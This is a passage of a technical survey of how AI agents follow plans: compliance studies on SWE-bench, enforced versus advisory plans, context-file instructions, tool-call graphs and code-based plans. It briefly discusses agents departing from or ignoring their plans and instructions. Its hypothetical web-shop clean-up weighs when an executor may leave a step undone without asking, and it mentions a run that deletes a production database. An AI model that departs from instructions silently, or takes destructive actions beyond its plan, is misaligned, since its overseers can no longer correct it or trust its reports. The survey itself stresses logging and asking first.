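The link between compliance and success within the standard setting is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly better in the runs that fixed the bug. For DeepSeek-V3 the difference was not significant (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini complied slightly better in its failed runs, because it followed the plan more closely on hard bugs, which it was less likely to fix anyway, but this difference was not significant either.

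The comparison with no plan is better evidence that the plan helped, because all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely but had the largest drop without it, so a plan can apparently help an executor that doesn't follow it closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan keeps the model's step-by-step reasoning directed at the goal.

Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept to much of the standard order even without being given it, which suggests that some of their compliance was habit from training. The researchers tested this with a plan that put the patch before reproduction, making the order N, P, R, V. Devstral-small still reproduced bugs first. Its order compliance in successful runs was 0.75, which is what the old order scores against the new plan, since N, P, R and V then start in positions 1, 3, 2 and 4. Its order compliance under the standard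 plan with reminders had been 0.99. An executor can therefore score almost perfectly on a plan it would have carried out anyway, and that score is little evidence of what it will do when a plan conflicts with its habits.

### Incomplete plans

When the plan omitted reproduction and listed only navigation, patch and validation, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than they did with no plan at all, and they fixed notably fewer. The shortened plan left them free to reproduce the bug, but they often behaved as if it had ruled that out. Leaving out validation badly hurt GPT-5 mini, which relied on that phase to catch its own wrong patches. It made little difference to DeepSeek-V3, which tended to skip validation when it had no plan.

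Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan, but DeepSeek-R1's results inflate this effect. When its plan lacked the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool calls as plain text in 349 cases, so SWE-agent could not run them and eventually ended the session. The same fault appeared in 413 cases when the only change to the plan was a harmless summary phase added at the end. These failures concern the model's ability to use the harness and show little about how it treats a plan.

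The summary had little effect on the other three models. Adding a step to run the project's existing tests first hurt DeepSeek-V3, probably because the long test output led it to repair the test environment instead of looking for the bug. The added step made little difference for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which often ran existing tests without being told to.

Differences of a few bugs mean little in this study because outcomes varied between runs of the same plan. When the researchers ran the standard plan three times, the share of the 497 bugs that were fixed in some runs but not others ranged from 19% for GPT-5 mini to 42% for DeepSeek-R1. Patching before reproduction raised DeepSeek-V3's total from 191 fixed bugs to 196, but the gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for this instability.

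### Reminders and harder bugs

Because a plan can lose influence as the context grows, Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps. All four models fixed more bugs, and the improvement remained on the bugs with stable outcomes.

Compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. If reminders worked by making executors carry out the listed phases, compliance should have risen wherever success did. According to the researchers, reminders stop the executor from drifting, for example into unrelated directories. Reading unrelated files still counts as navigation, so the compliance score would not reflect that kind of drift or any reduction in it.

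On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average across the models and settings. The DeepSeek models in particular spent much of their effort alternating between navigation and patching and never reached validation. The researchers attribute the drop to harder bugs and to a smaller chance that the models had seen the solutions in training, but the comparison doesn't separate these causes. It also covers only 31 of the 266 Python bugs, because the models fixed so few that the researchers kept only those that at least one model had fixed under the standard plan.

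### Plans that models write for themselves

Oota and colleagues had each model write its own plan instead of following one written by people, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, so a departure could not come from one party misunderstanding another. Their study compared the advisory plan and the router described earlier with a ReAct executor that had no plan. The models could declare a predefined or sequential plan, a hierarchical plan that splits the task into subgoals for separate workers, or a search plan that tries several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result.

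The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a simulated home that the agent explores through text), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (software bugs). For runs with an advisory plan, a program matched the declared steps with the executor's actions. A run counted as keeping its structure only if every step the program could score had a matching action, in the declared order. Extra actions between steps were allowed. The table gives the range across the three models.

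| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for how often executors kept the plan's structure on three benchmarks. That range omits WebArena, where they kept it far more often, and the lowest result, 12% for Gemma-4-26B on SWE-bench Verified. The paper's text gives 65.6–69.1% for WebArena, which does not match its table.

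A test that counts a plan as followed only if every step is carried out gets harder as plans grow, even if the executor is equally reliable on each step. If it carries out each step with probability q, independently of the others, it follows all n steps with probability qⁿ. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 fully followed 39.2% of the plans with four or five steps, which implies a q of about 0.81. At that rate it should fully follow roughly 26% of the plans with six or seven steps. It actually followed 31%, so plan length alone is enough to explain the decline. On ALFWorld, the same calculation for Gemma-4-26B predicts about 36%, but the model fully followed only 5%.

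The fall was probably steeper partly because many of the longer ALFWorld plans were hierarchical. Gemma-4-26B followed 49% of its sequential plans, which averaged about four steps, but under 1% of its hierarchical plans, which averaged ten. The experiment doesn't show how long sequential plans would have fared against short hierarchical ones, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of plan type.

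The verdicts are also uncertain. Two people independently judged 100 ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The program's agreement with each person was about as weak, at 0.31 and 0.34. One of the printed runs shows why plan-following is hard to judge. The plan listed two paths to heating a tomato, one starting at the fridge and the other at the countertop. The executor opened the fridge, then moved on to the countertop and took a tomato there. A person might see this as a sensible use of the plan, but a check that requires every step of both paths would count it as a failure. Jia and colleagues make the related point that comparing a run with one reference path can penalise valid runs that take a different route.

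### What enforcement added

Under the router, the executor's own program fixed the order of steps, so the researchers counted those runs as faithful by construction and did not test their structure. The informative result is whether success improved, which the table shows as the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Model | No plan | Advisory plan | Model's own choice, enforced | Best single way of planning, enforced |
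|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-26B | 11.2 | 15.3 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 22.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Gemma-4-26B | 12.7 | 12.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

The paper's headline gains are for DeepSeek-V4. On ALFWorld its success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92, while on the software bugs the rise was smaller, from 0.36 to 0.44. These gains compare an advisory plan with the best single way of planning, which the researchers could identify only after running all four on every task. When the router used what the model itself had declared, DeepSeek-V4 reached 0.72 and about 0.42. These last two figures are the relevant ones for what happens when an agent has to execute its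 own declaration.

The 0.92 also comes from the search executor, which made 3.3 attempts per task on average and had a model judge pick one. To measure the effect of the extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the plain ReAct executor three times and used the same judge. DeepSeek-V4 then solved 53% of the ALFWorld tasks, and in 60% at least one of the three attempts succeeded. Most of the gain on ALFWorld therefore did not come from repetition. On SWE-bench Verified, three plain attempts and a judge solved 41.0%, almost the same as enforcing the model's own choice, so there is little evidence on that benchmark that enforcement helps beyond the extra attempts.

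Plan quality does not explain the ALFWorld gains. DeepSeek-V4 solved 48% of the tasks with its advisory plans and 64% with the sequential executor, although a judge model rated both its advisory and sequential plans 2.84 out of 3. The sequential executor also revised its plan after each step, while the ReAct executor had no set procedure for doing so.

"Faithful by construction" means only that the software starts the steps in order. The run may still end before the last one. On SWE-bench Verified, the executor for predefined plans finished about 30% of its steps and completed the whole plan in 1% of the tasks. It still fixed about 37% of the bugs with DeepSeek-V4, so most of its successes must have come from unfinished plans.

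In this study, an advisory plan helped little compared with no plan, and on SWE-bench Verified it lowered DeepSeek-V4's score by two points. Liu and colleagues, however, found that removing the plan lowered the performance of all four models they tested. The two studies used plans from different sources. SWE-agent's plan reflects long-standing practice among programmers, while the ReAct executor received a plan the model had just written, which may have added little to what it would have done anyway.

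### Instructions that apply to every task

Benchmark plans cover one task at a time. Developers also settle choices for all future tasks in a context file, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that coding agents load when they start in a project. Its instructions may prescribe how to name functions or where to put tests. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked whether 6,541 changes made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex in 268 public projects followed such instructions.

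A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the files. Only 8,726 explicitly prescribed a concrete action, and 6,552 of those also looked checkable from the files that an agent changes. "Run the linter", for instance, clearly tells the agent to run a program that checks code style, but the finished code does not show whether it did. For each checkable instruction, another model wrote ten small checking programs and ten pairs of invented changes, each with one change that obeyed the instruction and one that broke it. The researchers kept a program if it classified at least two pairs correctly and a second program largely agreed with it.

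This produced a check for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 applied to at least one real change. Agents always followed 54.4% of these, never followed 37.3%, and sometimes followed the other 8.3%.

Part of this split is due to sparse evidence. Half of the instructions applied to three changes or fewer, and an instruction with a single change can only score 0% or 100%. But 86% of the 819 instructions with at least five changes also scored 0% or 100%. If agents had an independent 60% chance of following an instruction on each change, only about 9% of instructions with five changes would have such scores (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵). Most cases must therefore depend on something particular to the instruction, its project or its check.

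Errors in the checking programs may account for much of the measured noncompliance. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the accepted programs by hand and found that 27 did not implement their instruction correctly. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction as a requirement, so a program might demand one particular file name and always fail an agent that followed the real rule. The programs also checked the whole file after a change and could not isolate the lines the agent had edited, so if a file already broke a naming rule, every agent that edited it failed. Other flaws favoured the agents, since many programs reported compliance whenever they found no evidence either way.

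Agents complied more often with instructions about how to write the code (63.6% on average) than with those about testing (49.2%), and this difference held when the researchers dropped instructions with little evidence. Compliance with instructions about the development process, such as how to format commit messages, averaged 34.0%, but too few of these instructions had enough evidence to support a firm conclusion. Copilot followed 66.0% of its instructions on average, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. Copilot's lead over Claude Code also held when the researchers dropped instructions with little evidence, but the projects gave the three agents different kinds of instructions, so the figures do not show which agent follows instructions best.

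The study also did not compare its results with the same projects without the instruction. An agent that names its functions in the prescribed style may use that style by default, just as Devstral-small has a default order of work. Voria and colleagues cite one controlled experiment in which agents used the tools named in a context file far more often than other tools. So instructions clearly have some effect, but a compliance rate of 60% does not mean that they caused 60% of the behaviour.

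If a plan settles ten choices, the executor may ignore several of them. A planner who checks two or three that the executor follows learns little about whether it follows the others.

### When departing from a plan is good judgement

Some departures from the plan improve the result. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase when the bug report already contained everything needed to find the fault. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, each model fixed some bugs that it had not fixed with the plan. After the researchers allowed for unstable outcomes, 31 such cases remained across the four models. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty reproduction test, and the model kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers caution that a model may be able to write the correct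 patch because it remembers the fix from its training.

They conclude that "strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial", and recommend using compliance scores as a signal for monitoring and training, not as a target to maximise. Their formulas support this, because the score depends on how many kinds of work differ from the plan and ignores the consequences. A run that skips reproduction for an obvious spelling mistake but otherwise follows the plan scores 1 on fidelity and 3/4 on each of the other components, for an overall score of about 0.83. A run that completes all four phases but also deletes a production database scores about 0.93 overall, because the deletion counts as only one kind of action outside the plan and lowers fidelity to 4/5.

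Whether a departure is sensible depends on what the executor has learned since the planner wrote the plan and on what happens if the executor is wrong. Let q be the probability that departing is right, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and c the cost of asking the planner, who is assumed to know the answer. Relative to following the plan, departing without asking is worth q·G − (1 − q)·L, and asking is worth q·G − c. Departing without asking is therefore the best option only if

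(1 − q)·L < c and q·G > (1 − q)·L.

Suppose the plan for the web shop is to archive p1 and p2, and the executor finds that a developer opened p2 this morning. It is 90% sure that the team would now want to keep p2. If it leaves p2 alone and is wrong, someone has to spend two minutes archiving it tomorrow. With a 10% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 0.2 minutes. Asking might take the team ten minutes, so the executor should leave p2 running and report that it did.

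Suppose the executor also notices that nobody has used p3, the other team's preview, and is equally sure that its owners would want it archived. If it archives p3 and is wrong, the other team may spend three hours rebuilding its work, so the expected loss from archiving without asking is 18 minutes. The executor should ask first if archiving p3 would save someone more than about eleven minutes, and otherwise follow the plan. The two cases differ only in how much harm a mistake would do. Doing less than the plan prescribes is usually easy to correct, unless a later step depends on the missing one, while going beyond the plan can affect people who never saw it.

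This rule relies on the executor's own estimates of q and L. The agents in UnderSpecBench took little account of the stakes, so it would be unwise to let executors apply the rule unaided. The planner can help by attaching a reason to each step. If a step reads "Archive p2, because nobody has used it for thirty days", the executor can notice when the reason no longer holds.

An open revision is also easier to assess than a silent one. Oota and colleagues instructed their judge model to compare later actions with the revised plan when the executor had explicitly revised the remaining steps, and not to penalise a valid change. An open revision lets the planner see what changed and reverse it. In the web shop, the team can check a log entry such as "p2 left running, opened this morning" in a few seconds. If the executor leaves no note and p2 is still running the next day, the team cannot tell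 whether the executor used its judgement or overlooked the step.

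## Plans as graphs of tool calls

In a plan written as a graph of tool calls, each node names a tool and gives its arguments. An edge between two nodes means that one must wait for the other, usually because it needs the other's result. The planner doesn't know that result yet, so it writes a placeholder for it. Ordinary software usually starts the steps, so a model can't silently skip one, as it could when following a plan in prose.

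*An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of calculating how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. The planner, a language model, writes three tasks. Task 1 searches for Microsoft's value, task 2 searches for Apple's, and task 3 is a calculation with $1 and $2 in its arguments as placeholders for the search results. A scheduler in the runtime starts each task once its inputs are complete. It runs both searches at once, replaces $1 and $2 with the results, and then starts the calculation. The scheduler needs no language model, whereas a ReAct agent would call one before each search and again before the calculation.

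The graph specifies which tools run, which ones have to wait, and where each result goes, but not the values that will replace placeholders such as $1 and $2. Leaving these values open hardly matters if the next step is a calculation, but it matters a great deal if that step deletes whatever the previous one found.

### Three systems from 2023

*HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song et al., 2023) uses ChatGPT to plan work for specialised AI models on Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. ChatGPT gives each task a type, an ID, the IDs of the tasks it depends on, and its arguments. One example copies the pose from a photo into a new picture of a girl reading a book. Task 0 detects the pose, and task 1 generates the picture from the text and task 0's output, which the plan represents with a placeholder.

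HuggingGPT's plan names a type of task but no particular model. After planning, the system finds models of the right type, ranks them by number of downloads and gives descriptions of the top few to ChatGPT, which picks one. The plan therefore leaves the choice of tool open, and Hugging Face users unknowingly influence it through their downloads.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, wanted to reduce costs. Their planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs, a worker calls the tools and stores the results under labels such as #E1, and a solver, another model call, reads the plan with the results and writes the answer. ReAct costs more because the model rereads the whole context at every step. Let c be the length in tokens of the instructions and the question, s the length of the worked examples in the prompt, d the text that each step adds, and k the number of steps. The input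 is then roughly

ReAct: k(c + s) + d·k(k − 1)/2

ReWOO: 2c + s + k·d.

With c = 400, s = 600 and d = 300, five steps take 8,000 tokens with ReAct and 2,900 with ReWOO. Ten steps take 23,500 tokens with ReAct and 4,400 with ReWOO.

Across six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct with the same model, GPT-3.5. The paper reports an absolute accuracy gain of 4.4%, but the gains it lists for individual benchmarks average only 2.6 percentage points. Planning without seeing any tool results did not lower average accuracy on these tasks, most of which were questions that a few searches or calculations could answer.

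Xu and colleagues then made every tool return "No evidence found." On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero, and ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. ReAct often went back and forth between two failing tools until it ran out of context. ReWOO completed its plan regardless, and the solver presumably answered from what the model already knew. Continuing after a tool fails is an advantage when the task is to answer a question, but in the web shop, the deletion step could receive an error message instead of a list of deployments.

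The researchers also describe plans that rested on a wrong expectation. One plan called for looking up a person on Wikipedia and having a model extract the person's age from the result, which might not contain it. When a household task requires "some vase" and the planner can't see where the vases are, it has to write steps for every drawer and shelf.

Kim and colleagues' LLMCompiler can send results back to the planner, which then writes a new graph. This helps when the right next step depends on the result of the last one. Replanning also lets the planner make choices that it would otherwise have left to the executor. On HotpotQA, LLMCompiler was 1.8 times as fast as ReAct and 3.4 times cheaper.

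But a graph doesn't have to limit the executor much. One of ReWOO's tools is a language model, and in LLMCompiler a tool may be an agent. A graph with the single node "agent: remove the old previews" is valid, and it leaves all sixteen courses of action open.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) reran versions of ReWOO and LLMCompiler on current benchmarks, with full tool descriptions and 32 tool calls or attempts per turn. LLMCompiler's lower success rates coincided with invalid planner outputs, wrong arguments and turns that ended before all the required calls had run. *HyperAgent* (Zhai, Tan and colleagues, 2026) leaves more of the work, including much of the choice of tools, until run time, when the state is known. Its planner writes a graph of subtasks, and the system looks for supporting tools when it reaches each one. If a subtask lacks a required input, such as a deployment's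 ID, the system searches for a tool that produces it.

### The clean-up as a graph

For the web shop, a planner might write this:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List deployments | Previews only | Nothing |
| 2 | Delete deployments | The old ones from step 1 | Step 1 |
| 3 | Send message | To the team's channel, naming what step 2 deleted | Step 2 |

The graph settles two of the four choices. Step 2 names the tool for deleting, which rules out archiving, and the message goes out after the deletion, so nobody can approve the deletion first. The executor still has to decide what "old" means and how to treat p3, the other team's preview. With two options for each, there are four possible courses of action, or 2 bits of choice.

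| Meaning of "old" | The other team's preview | Step 2 deletes |
|---|---|---|
| Created over 30 days ago | Included | p1, p2, p3, p4, p5 |
| Created over 30 days ago | Left alone | p1, p2, p4, p5 |
| Unused for over 30 days | Included | p1, p2, p3 |
| Unused for over 30 days | Left alone | p1, p2 |

Two of the four courses of action delete the other team's preview, and two delete previews that the team still uses. The prose request allowed four times as many courses, but half of those archived the deployments, so the team could have undone a mistake. A planner that writes a graph has to name a tool, so it chooses between deleting and archiving even if it has never considered whether the team wants the previews back. In prose, it could have written "remove" and left that choice to the executor.

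Something also has to turn "the old ones from step 1" into a list of IDs. A scheduler that only replaces placeholders would paste in the entire result of step 1, and step 2 would delete all eight previews. The planner could add a node in which a language model selects the old ones, and that model would then make both open choices. Alternatively, if the listing tool can filter by owner and date of last use, the planner can request the team's own previews that nobody has used for thirty days, and step 2 can safely delete everything in the result. If the tool can filter only by creation date, the filter returns p1 to p5 every time. A plan that uses it leaves zero bits of discretion and still deletes p3, because the person who designed the listing tool has effectively decided what "old" means.

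The graph limits the damage even when a model chooses the targets. Under an advisory plan, the executor could produce 59,049 end states. If software runs the graph and the model only fills in the IDs for step 2, the model can delete or leave each of the ten deployments, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end states, or 10 bits. If the runtime also rejects any ID that was not in the result of step 1, only the eight previews are at risk. That leaves 2⁸ = 256 end states, or 8 bits, none of which takes down the live shop.

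### When the plan leaves the order open

Suppose step 3 instead sends a fixed text, "We have removed the old previews." That step no longer needs the output of step 2, so the planner may not draw an edge between them. LLMCompiler's scheduler starts each task as soon as its inputs are ready, so it could send the message before the deletion has finished, or if the deletion fails.

Leaving the order open was a deliberate strategy in automated planning, the older branch of AI that derives plans from formal descriptions of actions. Planners of this kind follow a principle called least commitment. Nau (2004), in *Plan-Space Planning*, a set of lecture slides, describes it as committing to orderings and instantiations only when necessary, where an instantiation is the choice of a particular object for a step. In *Basic POCL Planning Algorithm*, an unfinished plan has four parts:

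⟨A, L, O, B⟩

A is the set of actions. L is a set of causal links, each connecting an action that establishes a condition to an action that needs it. O contains the constraints on the order of actions, and B contains the constraints on the objects each action may use. In the web shop, O would put the listing before the deletion, and B could require that the executor delete only what belongs to the team.

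A classical planner works from a formal description of every action's preconditions and effects. If one step could undo what another relies on, the planner adds a constraint on their order or on the objects they use. Every order that the finished plan allows reaches the goal. This guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that the planner has a complete description of the initial state and that nothing else changes the world while the plan runs.

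A language model has no such guarantee, because it infers a tool's effects from a prose description. If two nodes have no edge between them, the order may not matter, or the planner may have missed a dependency. The scheduler will run them in parallel either way. Tool-call graphs also rarely have anything like B. They record that the IDs come from step 1, but usually not which of those IDs the deletion may use.

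### Prose compiled into steps

Some systems keep the plan in prose but give it a graph-like structure. *RunAgent* uses a compiler that looks for reserved words in the steps. Some of these words mark the use of a tool, Python code or a language model. IF and GOTO control which step runs next, and FORALL repeats an instruction for every item in a list. *RunAgent* introduced FORALL because language models often handled only some of the items, which would be a risk in a clean-up.

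RunAgent's software detects these words itself and enforces the order of the steps, but language models still make many of the decisions. In an IF step, a model judges whether the condition holds. In a step marked for a tool, the system picks the tool by comparing descriptions or by asking a model. At the start, a model derives a list of constraints from the task, such as that nobody can attend two meetings at once. After each step, models decide whether to check the output against the list, which constraints are relevant, and whether the output breaks any of them.

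When a step fails, RunAgent retries it with a description of the error. If the retries run out, a fallback model carries out the step directly, and the run continues without further checks. For a maths problem, this at least produces an answer. If the failed step were the deletion in the web shop, the model could only write text about the deletion, and the next step might wrongly tell the team that the previews were gone.

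The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five sets of problems. RunAgent ran on GPT-4o. In the middle column, GPT-4o received the same plan as RunAgent and carried it out by itself.

| Problems | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with the plan | RunAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 58.3 | 46.9 | 81.1 |
| Trip planning | 3.1 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| Statistics | 72.2 | 70.8 | 80.6 |
| Calculus | 70.7 | 65.9 | 78.1 |
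| Differential equations | 50 | 42 | 62 |

The advisory plan made GPT-4o worse on every set except trip planning. The paper suggests that the plan shifts the model's attention from solving the problem to carrying out the plan, while nothing ensures that it follows the steps one by one. RunAgent did better than both alternatives on all five sets. On calendar scheduling, it still reached 75.4% without the constraint checks, so most of its lead over the advisory plan came from other features, such as the fixed order, the generated code or the retries, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

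The paper describes the trip-planning results as a similar trend, but they are much weaker. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 34.8% of these problems with no plan or special software, more than twice RunAgent's rate. PlanGEN, a system using the same Gemini model, reached 41.6%. A stronger model therefore did better without RunAgent's structure than a weaker model did with it. GPT-4o also wrote the plans, so some of RunAgent's failures may have come from faithfully following bad plans.

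### Nodes with their own context

When one model works through a whole task, its context fills up with details of the parts it has already finished. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) gives each node of a graph its own context to avoid this. In its system, Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), a supervisor model divides a task into a graph of subtasks. For each subtask, a planner writes a local plan and an executor carries it out. Both see only the subtask's description, the results of the subtasks it depends on, and the actions taken so far within it.

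In one example, a traveller wants to visit cities in Illinois but doesn't name them. The first node picks the cities. Then one node looks for flights and another for accommodation, and neither sees the other's searches. When the flight node finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, its planner considers other transport while the accommodation node carries on. After each batch of nodes finishes, the supervisor checks whether the rest of the graph still makes sense and can rewrite, add or remove nodes.

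Li and colleagues compared TDP with ReAct and with Plan-and-Act, which writes one plan for the whole task and revises it along the way. All three used the same two base models. The first two rows for each model come from TravelPlanner, where agents plan trips under constraints such as a budget. ScienceWorld simulates simple experiments, and its scores are average rewards.

| Model | Measure | ReAct | Plan-and-Act | TDP |
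|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Hard travel constraints met | 15% | 10% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Trips meeting every constraint | 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | HotpotQA answers correct | 72% | 57% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ScienceWorld reward | 58.3 | 45.4 | 56.2 |
| GPT-4o | Hard travel constraints met | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | Trips meeting every constraint | 0% | 2.5% | 0% |
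| GPT-4o | HotpotQA answers correct | 73% | 48% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | ScienceWorld reward | 50.6 | 49.7 | 53.2 |

TDP clearly beat Plan-and-Act on HotpotQA and ScienceWorld while using 70% to 82% fewer output tokens. Its results against ReAct are mixed, and the token comparison doesn't include ReAct. Nearly every trip broke at least one constraint under every method, and a success rate of 0.8% means that only one of the 120 trips succeeded.

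The paper emphasizes a different HotpotQA measure, the accuracy of the answers an agent delivered. With GPT-4o, this was 82% for TDP and 73% for ReAct. If TDP got 69 of 100 questions right and 82% of its delivered answers were correct, it delivered about 84 answers. ReAct delivered all 100 and got 73 right. TDP's higher figure therefore comes from leaving about 16 questions unanswered, although Li and colleagues say that selective answering does not explain the gain. When a plan deletes things, stopping may be better than guessing, but the benchmark doesn't show whether TDP stopped on the right questions.

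Isolation also limits the information an executor can use to make the choices left open to it. If the listing node passes on IDs and dates but omits the owners, the deletion node can't tell that p1 and p3 have different owners. Whoever decides what one node passes to the next therefore decides which distinctions the next executor can make.

### Missing branches

Many developers now write the graph themselves, in frameworks such as LangGraph or Microsoft's Agent Framework. The developer is then the planner, and language models run inside the nodes. These graphs may contain loops, as well as routers, which are nodes that pick the next step, often by having a model return that step's name.

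*Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies 783 of the 861 problem reports it collected from 13 frameworks as faults in the design of the graph. One router sent work to a step called "researcher_tool_node", but the developer had registered the step as "researcher_tools". In another graph, an analysis step passed its work to a checking step, which always sent it back. The loop had no exit, so a single run cost $47,000.

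Only about a quarter of the faults were visible in the shape of the graph. The others depended on how steps behave, for example when two parallel steps write to the same shared slot and the framework keeps only the last value. If the web shop had one node to delete previews and another to delete unused test databases, and both wrote to a slot called "summary", the team's message might mention only one of the deletions. No edge connects the two nodes because neither depends on the other, but the order in which they finish affects the result.

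Chen and colleagues built a checker, APSIS, that finds such faults without running the graph. It reads the graph from the developer's code as a set of facts and compares them with logical rules. The rule for a misspelled route is

fault(v) ⇐ target(v, t) ∧ t ≠ ε ∧ ¬resolves(t),

which means that step v is faulty if it can route to a target t, t is not empty, and no step has that name. The researchers tested APSIS on 135 faulty graphs and their repaired versions. It flagged 84% of the faulty ones and 8% of the repaired ones. Language models asked to do the same job found between 77% and 88% of the faults, but also flagged about half to two thirds of the repaired graphs.

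The frameworks' own checks caught none of the 135 faults. This is partly a selection effect, since developers are unlikely to report a mistake the framework has already caught. The better evidence for APSIS comes from projects outside the test set, where it found 36 previously unknown faults. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three.

APSIS treats a router's decision as a free choice among its targets. It can establish that every branch leads somewhere, but it doesn't check whether the router picks the right one, and it can't detect a missing branch for a case the developer overlooked. The clean-up graph has no branch for previews that belong to another team, so p3 takes the same path as p1. An executor working from prose might have stopped to ask about p3, but a runtime continues because the call is valid.

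### Valid calls with wrong arguments

A tool's schema lists its required arguments and their types. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) reports that small language models often produce invalid calls even when the plan names the right tools, for example by leaving out required fields or supplying values of the wrong type. The paper's method therefore checks each call's arguments against the schema before the call runs. If a call fails, a repair step tries to fix it without changing the rest of the plan. Repairs are subject to a fixed limit for the whole run.

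A dedicated mode for function calls doesn't reliably prevent mistakes either. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, one comparison on tasks with several calls found an average of about 77.5 incorrect calls in such modes, against 21 when researchers prompted the models for the calls in text.

A schema can't catch the most serious mistake in the clean-up, because the deletion tool requires a list of IDs and "p3" is as valid an ID as "p1". The team could add a gate that looks up the owner of each deployment and rejects the call if any belongs to someone else, much like the constraints on objects in a classical plan. This would protect p3 but not p4 and p5, which belong to the team and are still in use, unless someone also wrote the intended meaning of "old" into the gate.

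## Plans as executable code

A program can state the intended meaning of "old" in one line that selects the team's previews nobody has used for more than thirty days. An interpreter runs that line, like every branch and loop in an executable plan, exactly as written.

Agents use code in two ways, which differ in what directs the task. A model can write a short script as its next action, read the output and then decide what to do. The script replaces a few tool calls, and the model still directs the task. Alternatively, a program can direct the whole task and call a model only at certain points.

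### Code as a single action

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which every action is a piece of Python code. The interpreter returns the output or an error message, and the model then writes the next piece. To look up when each of eight previews was last used, an agent that makes ordinary tool calls needs eight calls, while a CodeAct agent can write one loop.

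The researchers compared Python with plain text and with JSON, a common data format for tool calls, on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. Python had the best success rate for 12 of 17 models, though two of those were three-way ties at equally poor rates. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python and 53.7% with text, the next best format. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with Python. Most of the open models solved under 15% in any format, and all 17 models are now long out of date.

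In late 2025, Anthropic added a similar feature to its platform called programmatic tool calling. The developer marks which tools a script may call, and Claude writes a Python script that runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. When the script calls a tool, it pauses until the developer's application returns the result. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding out which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget. If the model calls the tools directly, more than 2,000 expense items enter its context and it has to add them up. A script does the sums in code, so only the names of the two or three employees who overspent enter the context.

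Anthropic found that having the model call tools from a script cut average token use on complex research tasks by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297, with small gains in accuracy on two sets of tests. Its later documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, reports a 38% saving in billed input tokens on a benchmark with 75 project-management tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of airline, retail and telecom tasks that need only one or two calls per turn, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. A script saves tokens by keeping data out of the context, so it saves little when there is little data.

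Anthropic also reports a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, when agents write code to call tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside systems. The figure comes from a single illustrative task, copying a meeting transcript into a customer record, and is not a benchmark result.

An independent test had more mixed results. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) registered his analysis in advance and ran three open models on 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. In one condition, the models also got short descriptions of the data each tool returns.

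| Model | Direct calls | Code, with descriptions | Code, no descriptions | Tokens saved by code with descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 70% |
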